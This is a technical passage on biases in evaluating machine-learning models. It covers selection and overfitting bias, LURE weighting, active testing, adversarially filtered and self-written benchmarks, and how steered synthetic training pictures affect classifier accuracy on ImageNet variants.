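Statistical bias means that the sample doesn't represent the population. If a team labels the photographs for which the model's predictions have the highest entropy, the sample will usually be harder than average, so the measured error will be too high. This happens even if the model has never trained on those photographs.

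Overfitting bias is the underestimate of a model's error that comes from measuring it on data the model was fitted to. The fitting can be indirect. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in two and picked the quarter of training runs that scored best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points, so choosing lucky seeds had raised the score on the examples used for selection but barely improved performance on other examples.

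*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) measures the same bias in a system that repeatedly modifies its own prediction method. The system reuses one evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples throughout its search, while the researchers withhold another 50,000. The gap between the improvements on the two sets shows how much the reused set exaggerates the gain. The researchers count the adoption of a modification as false if it doesn't improve the score on the withheld set.

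Since the two biases usually have opposite signs, they can partly cancel. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, correcting the statistical bias during training improved linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse, apparently because the surplus of hard examples had been offsetting some overfitting. They recommend the correction for testing, where overfitting should not be an issue. But if a team tunes its settings on photographs that the signal selected and then reports a score on the same photographs, the score contains both biases and could look plausible even if both are large.

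### Correcting the average with weights

Statistical bias has a remedy if the team selects at random with known probabilities. The Levelled Unbiased Risk Estimator (LURE), from Farquhar and colleagues, gives more weight to examples that were unlikely choices. If a team labels M examples from a pool of N without repeats, and qₘ is the probability with which it chose the m-th one, that example's weight is

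vₘ = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) · (1 / ((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1).

The estimated error is the sum of each example's weight times its error, divided by M. When every remaining example is equally likely to be picked at each draw, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the ordinary average.

In a hypothetical pool of four photographs, A, B, C and D, the classifier gets only A wrong, so its true error is 25%. The team can label only two. The classifier's prediction for A has the highest entropy, so at each draw the team makes A three times as likely to be picked as any other remaining photograph. The first draw therefore picks A with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6.

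If A comes first, its weight is 1 + 2/3 · (1 / (4 · 0.5) − 1), or 0.67. Its error counts as 0.67 and the other photograph's as 0, so the estimate is their average, 33%.

| Photographs labelled | Probability | Ordinary average | LURE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A first, then another | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Another first, then A | 30% | 50% | 28% |
| Two others | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all draws | | 40% | 25% |

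The ordinary average overstates the error by 15 points, while LURE is right on average. Any single estimate can still be wrong, as the 0% in the third row shows.

Suppose the classifier is right about A and confidently wrong about B. The ordinary average would be 20%, slightly too low. LURE would still average 25%, but 60% of the draws would miss B and give 0%, and the others would give between 50% and 83%. If the team never selected B because of its low entropy, all the estimates would be 0%, and no weighting could correct them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require every example to have some chance of selection, for instance by choosing uniformly at random in a fixed share of the draws.

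The probabilities may depend on the signal and on labels the team has already seen, but not on the labels of unchosen examples. A set of known failures breaks that rule, so LURE can't correct a score on such a set.

### Active testing

Choosing test examples well can also make an estimate more precise. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses LURE to measure a fixed model's error with fewer labels. Ideally, one would choose examples in proportion to their true loss. In the first four-photograph example, that would mean always choosing A. With a single label, A's weight would be 0.25 and the estimate exactly 25%.

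Nobody knows the true losses in advance, so Kossen and colleagues predict them with a second model, called a surrogate. Active testing that used groups of separately trained networks as surrogates needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler image datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Using the tested model's own entropy was less reliable. For a standard network trained on only 250 clothing pictures, entropy gave worse estimates than random sampling. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a much simpler model. On CIFAR-100, entropy underestimated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude. A team that selects training data using the production model's entropy should therefore choose its test examples with a different model.

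Disagreement was worse than entropy in the one experiment that compared them. Ignoring ambiguous pictures works for training, but a model still makes mistakes on them, so a test has to count those mistakes.

### Prediction-Powered Active Testing

In July 2026, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, added a strong outside model that cheaply predicts a label for every example in the pool. Treating those predictions as the truth would bring the outside model's mistakes into the score. Instead, the method uses them to reduce the noise in LURE:

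estimate = (1/M) · sum of vₘ · (ℓₘ − λ · (ℓ̃ₘ − R̃)).

Here ℓₘ is the loss on the m-th chosen example under its true label, ℓ̃ₘ is the loss under the outside model's label, and R̃ is the average of ℓ̃ over the whole pool. The coefficient λ sets the outside model's weight, and λ = 0 gives ordinary LURE. For any fixed λ, the term it multiplies averages out to zero, so the outside model's mistakes add noise but no bias.

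In the earlier pool, the classifier gets only A wrong. If λ is 1 and the outside model labels all four photographs correctly, the expression in brackets is 0.25 for each of them. The method then samples uniformly, all the weights are 1, and the estimate is exactly 25% whichever two photographs are labelled. If the outside model instead mislabels B, so that the classifier seems to be wrong there too, the estimate is 0% for half of the possible pairs and 50% for the other half, but its average is still 25%.

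Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on four regression datasets and two image datasets, with up to 500 labels and 1,000 trials each. They compared λ = 0.5, λ = 1 and a value they updated during testing.

| Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Regression | Lower typical error than random sampling, LURE and a method that fills in missing losses with predictions |
| Regression with very few labels | The method that fills in losses was sometimes better, but its estimates are biased |
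| CIFAR-100 | Lower typical error than all three alternatives |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Lower typical error than all three, except that λ = 1 only matched random sampling |
| LURE on both image datasets | Worse than random sampling |

The last result probably occurred because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. LURE stays unbiased in that case, but a single example with a large loss can make the estimate very inaccurate if that example was unlikely to be selected. The new method is less sensitive to this because it weights only the part of the loss that the outside model doesn't explain.

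The paper also derives confidence intervals, which earlier work on active testing had largely neglected. In four representative experiments, its intervals meant to contain the true error 90% of the time needed no more labels than the alternatives to reach that rate, and they were narrower.

### Why the weights don't work for guided generation

All these corrections assume a fixed pool of real examples. A team that ranks 100,000 road photographs by entropy and labels the top 1,000 gives the other 99,000 no chance of selection, so LURE can't correct the result. The team could instead use uniform random selection for 10% of the labels and entropy for the rest, and record every selection probability. No weight could then exceed 10. If 4% of the photographs belonged to a blind spot, the 100 uniform choices would include only about four of them, so the estimate, though unbiased, would be rough.

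Guided generation doesn't list the possible pictures or give each one a probability. Dividing by the factor π(x) from Deliberate Practice's ideal sampler would undo the steering in theory, but real guidance only approximates that sampler, and neither central method calculates how likely a finished picture was.

Even with exact probabilities, undoing the steering would give the classifier's average error on the unguided generator's pictures, not on real photographs. A scene that the generator never draws can't be selected, like photograph B when the team ignored it. If a picture of a tram is labelled "train", a classifier that correctly predicts "tram" is counted as wrong, whatever weight the picture gets.

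## Test sets that handicap or favour the model that shaped them

When a team retests a model on its past failures, the unfairness due to bad luck disappears. The test still understates the model's ability relative to other models, because those failures are concentrated in the model's lasting weaknesses. If the model writes the questions or supplies the answers, however, the test tends to overstate its ability.

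### Filtering a test with one model

Adversarial filtering makes a test harder by removing the questions that a chosen model, the adversary, finds easy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how this affects comparisons between language models. They adapted a method called AFLite, which works roughly like this:

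1. Train the adversary briefly on the task, then use it to turn every example into a list of numbers (its features).
2. Train many simple classifiers on those features, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. Remove every test question that a large enough share of the simple classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until a round removes very few.

Phang and colleagues filtered four English-language datasets with 18 adversaries. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The team then tested 18 models on the filtered sets. Each was a separate copy that started from the same pretrained model as one of the adversaries.

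Stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it, and guessing would give about 33%. Models that shared the adversary's base model were affected most. No model rose in the ranking on tests filtered with its own base model, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places.

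Models that share an ancestor can therefore share a handicap. In the steering loop, the successor usually continues from the production model's own weights, so it can have the same handicap. If a team instead builds the successor on a different base model, it avoids much of the handicap and looks better for that reason alone.

The rankings were also unstable when the adversary was unrelated to the models under test. Phang and colleagues suggest this is partly because the scores were close together. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few questions can reorder them. The filtered tests also contained more questions that the human annotators had disagreed on. Some of these may be mislabelled or have no single right answer, so a low score on them doesn't always indicate a weak model.

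Using a model to measure difficulty doesn't always put that model at a disadvantage. In *How Robust are Model Rankings*, Mishra and Arunkumar (2021) kept all the questions in a test of film reviews but gave more weight to the difficult ones, measuring difficulty with features from the language model RoBERTa. Eight of the ten models changed rank. The scores of RoBERTa and the two other large pretrained models fell the least, probably because the rest were much simpler and relied more on superficial cues.

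### Questions written to fool one model

People can also write questions specifically to make a model fail. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), crowdworkers wrote questions about pairs of sentences and saw immediately whether the model got them wrong. The model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third.

Phang and colleagues trained a range of models on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on ANLI. In the second and third rounds, the largest DeBERTa models beat chance, but most models did not, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. A model can score below chance like this only if something draws it towards the wrong answers, and the crowdworkers had been looking for questions that would do so. A successor that guessed at random would therefore have looked like an improvement.

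Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from ANLI because only two of the tested models had served as its adversaries. They recommend testing many different models and not judging a test's difficulty by the adversary's own score. The models in these experiments are now old, but the 2026 method HARDEN still chooses its rewritten test questions by how badly the model under test does on them.

### Models that write their own tests

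Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich studied the opposite bias in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages per language direction, and all three models translated every passage. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Either the model that wrote the passages or an independent translation metric scored the translations.

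The measure of bias is a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. A negative value means the model does better on its own test.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average rank on its own test | 1.222 | 1.222 | 1.123 |
| Average rank on the other two tests | 1.483 | 1.516 | 1.673 |
| Bias from writing and judging | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
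| Bias from writing alone | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |

Averaged over the four languages, each model ranked itself first. Ties were common, so the average ranks are well below 2. The only clear exception in a single language was Gemini on Kurdish, with a bias of 0.005. Writing the test alone created some bias, and also judging the answers increased it for all three models.

These figures probably exaggerate the bias in each model's own test, because the other two tests are biased as well. Suppose three models are equally good, but each one's test ranks it first and the others second and third. An unbiased average rank would be 2 for each model, so its own test places it one rank too high. But its average rank on the other two tests would be 2.5, so the measured bias would be 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Xu and colleagues accordingly describe their measure as relative.

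### Where the advantage comes from

Part of the advantage comes from asking a model to write a passage and its translation together, which favours passages the model can translate. For Gemini's Bemba passages, the average error score was 8.49 when the model wrote only the passage and 2.73 when it wrote both. But asking for passages alone did not remove the bias in either language Xu and colleagues checked.

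The models also repeated themselves in languages they handled poorly, even though the prompt asked for varied topics and styles. About 22% of Gemini's passages and 6% of GPT-4.1's contained heavy repetition. A model translated its own repetitive passages better than the other models did, which raised its score on its own test.

None of Claude's passages were this repetitive, yet Claude had the largest combined bias. Its bias from writing alone was the smallest, so most of the effect seems to come from how it judged translations, which more varied passages would not necessarily fix.

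To test the effect of variety, Xu and colleagues selected 50 of each model's 200 passages in three different ways and scored the translations with the independent metric:

| Passages | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 most similar to the model's others | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| 50 chosen at random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| 50 least similar to the model's others | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

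Compared with the most similar passages, the most varied ones reduced the bias by about 30% for Gemini and by a third for GPT-4.1, and eliminated it for Claude. When the models also judged the translations, variety made no significant difference for GPT-4.1.

Bias was generally smaller when the models wrote in English. In a separate test with open-ended chat prompts, Gemini's bias was −0.385 in Bemba and −0.018 in English. But a test in a widely spoken language can still be unfair. GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.2 in both English and Korean, almost the same as in Bemba, though Xu and colleagues call the bias in those two languages near zero.

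### Wrong answers in the answer key

When questions have a single correct answer, unlike in translation, the main problem seems to be the answer key. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven language models write their own tests and compared their scores on these with their scores on tests made by people. To allow for differences in difficulty, it divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. If the reference models average 60% on both tests, and a model scores 60% on the human test and 66% on its own, its self-bias is 0.1.

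The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues measured three possible causes separately. In mathematics, the model's own labels produced a bias of 0.092, its choice of topics 0.025 and its writing style 0.021. These biases add up to more than 0.103, so the causes must overlap, but labels were clearly the largest cause in both subjects.

OpenAI's o3-mini model judged about 12% of the labels to be wrong. Suppose a production model writes 100 questions and gets 12 of the labels wrong. If it gives the same answers when tested, it scores 100%. A successor that answers every question correctly scores 88%, so correcting the old model's mistakes lowers the score by 12 points.

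The SILENCER method tries to remove self-bias by combining several models:

1. Each model draws up a list of topics, and all the models use these lists to choose their own topics.
2. The models reword one another's questions.
3. Each model sees the others' answers before it settles on its final labels.
4. The software merges the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged test.

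Across three subjects and two ways of writing tests, the average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The average correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from merging the tests. With the main test-writing method in mathematics, the changes to topics, wording and labels lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging the tests with equal weights lowered it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights lowered it to 0.014. Dilution explains much of this drop. If each of three models writes a third of the questions, a model's bias of 0.10 on its own questions becomes about 0.03 on the whole test. The measured bias for an equal mix of three models was 0.031.

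Dilution does little to correct wrong labels. Label accuracy rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and a wrong answer shared by all the models would stay in the test. Weighting tests by agreement could also penalise a model that was right when the others were wrong. The method is probably more useful for comparing models from different companies than for comparing a production model with its successor, which may share many of its mistakes.

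### Comparing an old model with its successor

Suppose two classifiers always give the same answer to the same photograph. Out of 1,000 photographs, both are right on 700 and both are wrong on 100. The old model alone is right on another 100, and the successor alone is right on the last 100. Both are therefore 80% accurate, but the choice of test can make either one look far better:

| Test | Old model | Successor | Apparent gain |
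| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 photographs | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| The old model's 200 failures | 0% | 50% | +50 points |
| The successor's 200 failures | 50% | 0% | −50 points |
| The 300 photographs that at least one model gets wrong | 33% | 33% | 0 points |

Retesting the old model, which corrects for regression to the mean, would change nothing here because the model always gives the same answers. The problem is that only one model's failures determine the test.

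A team can avoid this by running both models on a large random set of unlabelled photographs and having people label only those on which the answers differ. The other photographs don't affect the difference between the models' scores, because two classifiers that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. In the example, this method takes between 200 and 300 labels instead of 1,000 and correctly shows that the models are equally accurate. It doesn't show how accurate they are, and it can't reveal a blind spot they share.

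If the old model writes the questions or the labels instead, its score is too high and the successor's gain looks too small. A closely related successor may also benefit from the familiar topics and wording, which would largely cancel that part of the bias. Wrong labels are more harmful, because the successor loses points for correcting the old model's mistakes.

### The rise on ImageNet-A

One of Longtail Guidance's most striking results comes from ImageNet-A, a test set built from photographs that another model failed to classify. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues created it for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by collecting photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and running them through two versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. They discarded a photograph if either version recognised it in any of ten crops, or gave the correct class a probability above 15%.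 They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 80.

The final set has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of them correctly. The original ResNet-50 scores 0%, more or less by construction, and a newly trained one scores 2.17%.

The photographs expose weaknesses that many image classifiers share with ResNet-50. ResNet-34, a smaller model from the same family that played no part in the selection, scored 1.87%, and the much older AlexNet scored 1.77%. Some later designs did much better, and the best of those tested scored 28.2%.

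Hayden and colleagues started with a ResNet-34 and trained it to distinguish 100 classes. They tested it on the 1,852 ImageNet-A photographs that belong to 41 of those classes:

| Training method | Accuracy | Approximate number correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 8.69% | 161 |
| Unsteered Stable Diffusion pictures | 11.18% | 207 |
| Dream-ID, the best earlier generation method | 12.13% | 225 |
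| Longtail Guidance with energy | 20.20% | 374 |
| Longtail Guidance with the Epistemic Head | 22.09% | 409 |
| Longtail Guidance with entropy | 22.70% | 420 |

The original classifier's 8.69% is higher than the 1.87% for ResNet-34 on the full set, probably because this version has different photographs and fewer classes to confuse.

The lead of about 10 points over Dream-ID is better evidence for Longtail Guidance than the rise of about 13 points over the original. Both methods improve the same kind of classifier, so any handicap from the selection should affect them about equally. With 1,852 photographs, each score has a standard error of about one point or less, so sampling error can't explain the lead.

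The rise over the original is harder to interpret because the original scored so low. It could lose at most 161 correct answers but gain about 1,700, which means many changes to a model will raise its score. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) raised a ResNet-50's score from 0% to 3.91% just by training it for ten more epochs on larger images. The other methods in Hayden and colleagues' comparison added between 1.0 and 3.4 points.

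A general effect of this size would still leave most of the gain unexplained. Random guessing among 100 classes would be right only 1% of the time, so disrupting the old answers couldn't alone produce a score of 22%, and the classifier must have learned something useful. However, the gain is less exceptional as a share of errors removed. With the Epistemic Head, Longtail Guidance removed about 15% of the errors on ImageNet-A, compared with 24% on the ordinary test for the same 100 classes.

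Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether difficult training examples improve results on ImageNet-A. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that training on the hard part of ImageNet raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by up to 2 points compared with a random sample of the same size. But Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A and saw no clear improvement on the remaining 20%. They had only about 30 photographs per class, while Hayden and colleagues generated 1,000, so quantity may explain part of the difference.

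It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from steering. As on Oxford Pets, Longtail Guidance was the only method that generated its pictures in stages, which could explain part of its lead.

It is also uncertain what the classifier learned. Li and colleagues suspect that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds cause many failures on ImageNet-A. They used heatmaps to see which parts of a photograph had driven a classifier's answer, and in about 70% of the mistakes they examined, the highlighted area missed the object entirely. Adding an object detector, which first locates the object, raised one large network's accuracy on the full set from 7.43% to 22.31% without any synthetic pictures.

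Steered pictures often show objects that are partly hidden or cut off, so training on them may have made the classifier rely less on the background. This could be checked with Li and colleagues' version of ImageNet-A, in which the photographs are cropped to the object. If Longtail Guidance helps much less on the cropped photographs than on the originals, the classifier has mostly learned to cope with backgrounds. If it helps about as much, the classifier has probably become better at recognising the objects themselves.

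The result might even be evidence about blind spots. Hendrycks and colleagues selected photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, regardless of its entropy, so the set can include confident mistakes. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a related network was 88% sure that a stingray was a volcano. If Longtail Guidance corrected many confident mistakes, steering by uncertainty would fix more kinds of mistakes than its design suggests. Hayden and colleagues don't report how uncertain the original classifier was about the photographs that its successor got right. Sorting those photographs by the original classifier's entropy would show how many had been confident mistakes, without new training or labels.

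## What tests on real held-out data show

ImageNet-A is an awkward test because it consists of photographs that another model misclassified. Most of the accuracy figures for Longtail Guidance and Deliberate Practice come from ordinary photographs chosen without any steering signal, and these figures are the strongest evidence for steering. But synthetic pictures of any kind can help a classifier, so steering can't be credited with the whole rise in accuracy.

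### Longtail Guidance on small datasets

Hayden and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on four small datasets and tested them on real photographs, averaging over three runs:

| Training data | Caltech101 | Cars | Flowers | Pets | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs only | 26.3 | 19.8 | 74.1 | 6.8 | 31.8 |
| With random distortions of the photographs (RandAugment) | 57.8 | 43.2 | 83.8 | 48.0 | 58.2 |
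| With unsteered pictures | 51.1 | 51.7 | 78.8 | 57.9 | 59.9 |
| With GIF pictures, steered by CLIP | 65.1 | 75.7 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| With Longtail Guidance pictures | 71.5 | 85.1 | 90.9 | 82.0 | 82.4 |

The best rival to Longtail Guidance is the Guided Imagination Framework (GIF), which starts from CLIP's encoding of a real photograph and searches for nearby encodings that are hard for CLIP to classify. Longtail Guidance beats GIF by 6.8 points on average and by at least 2.6 points on every dataset. It also surpasses GIF's final accuracy with about a quarter as many pictures.

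The full rise from 31.8% to 82.4% is much weaker evidence about steering, because unsteered pictures alone add 28.1 of those 50.6 points, and random distortions of the real photographs add nearly as much. The classifier also started with very low accuracy, and a deployed one would normally start much higher. On ImageNet-100, where the classifier had already trained on real ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 87.3% without synthetic pictures, 87.7% with unsteered ones and 90.3% with Longtail Guidance. The total gain there was only 3 points, but 2.6 of them were beyond what unsteered pictures added.

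Even the gap between unsteered and steered pictures doesn't measure the effect of steering alone, because the two sets also differed in their prompts and timing. Such details can matter a lot. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2023) trained ImageNet-100 classifiers entirely on unsteered pictures. Putting "a photo of" before the class name lowered accuracy by about five points, and making the generator follow the prompt less strictly raised it from 43.1% to 63.5%. These classifiers learned from no real photographs, so the effects would probably be smaller in Hayden and colleagues' experiments. They could also favour either set of pictures, since Longtail Guidance uses the "a photo of" wording.

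Another experiment on the flower dataset hints at what the steered pictures contribute. Hayden and colleagues had one model describe the steered pictures and another turn the descriptions into 40 prompts per class. They then generated new pictures from those prompts without steering. Accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 78.8% for hand-written prompts and 90.9% for Longtail Guidance itself. The steered pictures therefore seem to contain useful variety that words can partly convey. However, the new prompts are all for photographs, while the hand-written ones also include cartoons and sketches, which could explain some of the improvement. Prompts written in the same way from descriptions of unsteered pictures would have been a better control.

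### Rare and common classes on ImageNet-LT

ImageNet-LT, with its very uneven training set, is closer to the problem that steering is meant to solve. Hayden and colleagues started from a strong classifier whose training already compensated for this imbalance. They added 24 synthetic pictures per class and continued training:

| Classes | Real photographs per class | No synthetic data | Unsteered | Steered | Change from unsteered data | Further change from steering |
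| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 100–1,200 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 71.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Medium | 20–99 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 57.7 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Rare | 5–19 | 40.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 | +3.9 | +5.7 |
| All | | 60.6 | 61.5 | 61.9 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

Averaged over all classes, steering adds 0.4 points, less than half the gain from unsteered pictures. With 20,000 test photographs, each overall score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the gain from steering could be due to chance.

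The result for rare classes is much stronger. The scores imply that about 13% of the classes are rare, so they have roughly 2,600 test photographs and a standard error of about one point. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the 5.7-point difference. But the unsteered pictures again had different prompts, and prompts may matter most for rare classes, where the 24 synthetic pictures outnumber the real ones.

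The classifier did slightly worse on common classes when trained with unsteered pictures, and slightly worse still with steered ones. One plausible reason is that a classifier more likely to predict "forklift" will sometimes mislabel a more common vehicle as one. Hayden and colleagues don't report which mistakes became more frequent, so this is a guess.

The average also depends on how the test weights the classes. The ImageNet-LT test counts every class equally, but the rare classes supply at most about 2% of the training photographs. If classes appeared as often after deployment as they do in the training set, steered pictures would give an average accuracy about 0.3 points lower than unsteered ones. Steering may still be worthwhile if mistakes on rare objects are serious, but a team would need to decide this before looking at the scores.

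### A validation set inside the loop

Deliberate Practice uses accuracy on the real validation photographs to decide when to generate new pictures, and Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also tuned the guidance weight on ImageNet-100. Every decision based on these photographs can favour a classifier that happens to do well on them, even though the classifier never trains on them directly.

Deliberate Practice doesn't train on real photographs, so the team could also use the whole ImageNet training set, about 1.3 million photographs, as held-out data. A classifier trained on 6.5 million generated pictures scored 54.1% on the validation photographs and 54.84% on the held-out ones. If the loop had badly overfitted the validation set, the validation score should have been higher.

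This comparison isn't conclusive, because the held-out photographs may be easier. The equal-sized runs on ImageNet-100 allow a better check. Steering at the best guidance weight raised accuracy by 6.5 points on the validation photographs and 6.2 points on the held-out ones, so nearly all of the gain carries over to photographs that played no part in the loop. This is the cleanest evidence in either central paper that steering helps, because the two runs differed only in the guidance weight.

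Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also tested whether generating pictures in stages helps by itself. Without steering, adding pictures during training gave almost the same results as making them all in advance, provided training was long enough, so timing is unlikely to explain their gain. Timing may still matter in Longtail Guidance, where staged generation did help.

Steering also achieved higher accuracy with fewer pictures. On full ImageNet, a classifier trained on 13 million unsteered pictures reached 45.6% accuracy on the validation set. Deliberate Practice reached 47.9% with 640,000 pictures, half of them unsteered. Increasing that total to 13 million raised accuracy only to 51.2%.

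One result shows how validation data can still mislead. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared two rules for how long accuracy must stall before a new batch, a fixed waiting period and one that grows along with the dataset:

| Waiting period | Validation photographs | Held-out photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing | 68.04 | 69.25 |
| Fixed | 67.22 | 70.38 |

The growing period does better on validation but worse on the held-out set, which is about 25 times as large. Choosing by validation accuracy alone would therefore have meant picking the setting that did worse on the larger test. The team also preferred the growing period because it was easier to tune. The fixed run's two scores differ by 3.2 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 in the other runs, so it would be worth repeating that run before drawing a firm conclusion.

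### Ahead on one test and behind on another

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared their ImageNet-100 classifier with the best one from *Fake it till you make it*, which trained on more than 6 million unsteered pictures. Their classifier, trained with Deliberate Practice on 1.9 million pictures, scored 74.3% on the original validation set, against 73.3% for the other. But on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same classes, it scored 66.3%, against 72.3%.

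A six-point deficit on fresh photographs would normally suggest that a method had overfitted the older set. With about 1,000 photographs for these 100 classes in each version of ImageNet-V2, sampling error is also unlikely to explain all of it. But the classifiers that each team trained on real photographs point to a different explanation:

| Study | Training data | Original validation set | ImageNet-V2 | Drop |
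| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Askari-Hemmat and colleagues | Real photographs | 88.5 | 76.4 | 12.1 |
| Askari-Hemmat and colleagues | Steered pictures | 74.3 | 66.3 | 8.0 |
| Sariyildiz and colleagues | Real photographs | 87.4 | 82.5 | 4.9 |
| Sariyildiz and colleagues | Unsteered pictures | 73.3 | 72.3 | 1.0 |

The two classifiers trained on real photographs are about equally accurate on the original set, but they differ by 6.1 points on ImageNet-V2. That difference is almost exactly the size of the deficit, and steering can't be the cause because neither classifier used synthetic pictures.

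The two teams may have used different versions of the test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) released a main version, called MatchedFrequency, and two others, Threshold0.7 and TopImages. Sariyildiz and colleagues list ImageNet-V2 as three sets of 10,000 photographs, so they probably combined all three versions. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues don't say which they used. If they used only the main version, and if it is harder than the other two, that would explain the pattern. Adding 6.1 points to the steered classifier's score would produce a tie, assuming the choice of version affects all classifiers equally. Running both classifiers on the same photographs would show whether this explanation is right.

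The one-point lead on the original validation set is just as hard to interpret. It is small for a test of 5,000 photographs, and the validation set was part of the feedback loop for the steered classifier. The studies also used different network designs and prompts, and altered the training pictures in different ways. In Sariyildiz and colleagues' experiments, changing only how the pictures were altered raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on synthetic pictures from 28.4% to 43.1%, but moved the accuracy of one trained on real photographs by less than a point.

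Other comparisons between studies look better for Deliberate Practice, but they still mix the effect of steering with every other difference between the studies. On ImageNet-100, it leads by 10 points on sketches and 17 on artistic renditions. On full ImageNet, it scores 48.5% on ImageNet-V2, while another team's classifier, trained on 64 million unsteered pictures, scores 46.0%. The controlled runs, which show a gain of 6.2 points, are better evidence of what steering does.

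### Why synthetic test cases are tempting

These benchmarks contain plenty of labelled photographs. A team that wants to know how well its classifier recognises trains on the road has a harder problem. At one train for every 10,000 cars, a random sample with 100 trains contains about a million objects. If the classifier recognises 80% of those trains, the standard error is

√(0.8 · 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

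or 4 points. Halving it takes four times as many trains, and therefore about four million objects.

Detecting an improvement is also difficult. Suppose a successor recognises 10% of the trains that the old model missed or mistook (counted as a share of all trains), but now fails on 5% that the old model got right. The true gain is 5 points. Testing both models on the same n trains gives a standard error of

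√((0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) / n),

which is 3.8 points for 100 trains. For the gain to equal two standard errors, the team would need about 240 trains, or 2.4 million objects.

A generator can supply test cases far more easily. At the speed that Hayden and colleagues report for unguided generation, eight chips would make 10,000 pictures of trains in under half an hour, which would reduce the standard error to 0.4 points. But that standard error applies only to accuracy on generated pictures. If accuracy on generated pictures differs from accuracy on real trains by more than about 4 points, the 100 real trains will typically give a better estimate of the latter, and generating more pictures won't help.

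The team can measure this difference for cars and buses, where it has many real photographs, but the difference may not be the same for trains. Steered test pictures add to this problem because they are difficult for the old model in particular. Synthetic cases are still useful for finding possible failures to look for in real data, but they are much less useful for estimating how often failures happen.

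A team could find real trains without labelling a million objects by searching its recordings with a second model and having people check only the likely trains. This search would miss trains that the second model can't recognise, so the team would also need to check a random sample of the remaining objects. If the team records how likely each object was to be selected, it can correct the average for uneven sampling.

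### A test with four training sets

The published experiments mostly leave open whether a production model should steer its own data or whether any competent model would do. A fair test would start from four identical copies of the production model. One copy would continue training on real data alone. The other three would add equal numbers of pictures, which would be unsteered for one copy, steered by a different model for another, and steered by the production model itself for the third.

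| Comparison | What it isolates | Closest published result for Longtail Guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered pictures against no synthetic data | The value of generated pictures in general | +28.1 points on the four small datasets, +0.9 on ImageNet-LT |
| Steering by a different model against no steering | The value of concentrating on pictures that some model finds hard | +15.7 on the small datasets, using GIF |
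| Steering by the production model against steering by a different one | The value of matching this model's own weaknesses | +6.8 on the small datasets, also against GIF |
| Steering by the production model against no synthetic data | The total benefit | +50.6 on the small datasets, +1.3 on ImageNet-LT |

The small-dataset figures cover all four training sets, but GIF and Longtail Guidance differ in how they alter the pictures, when they generate them and which model does the steering, so the 6.8 points are only suggestive. Deliberate Practice has no training set steered by a different model, so its gain of 6.2 points over unsteered pictures could come from pictures that are difficult in general or from pictures that closely match the classifier's own weaknesses.

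For the comparisons to be fair, several things have to stay the same:

- **Training.** All four copies need the same real photographs and the same number of training steps. Otherwise, longer training could pass for a benefit of synthetic data.
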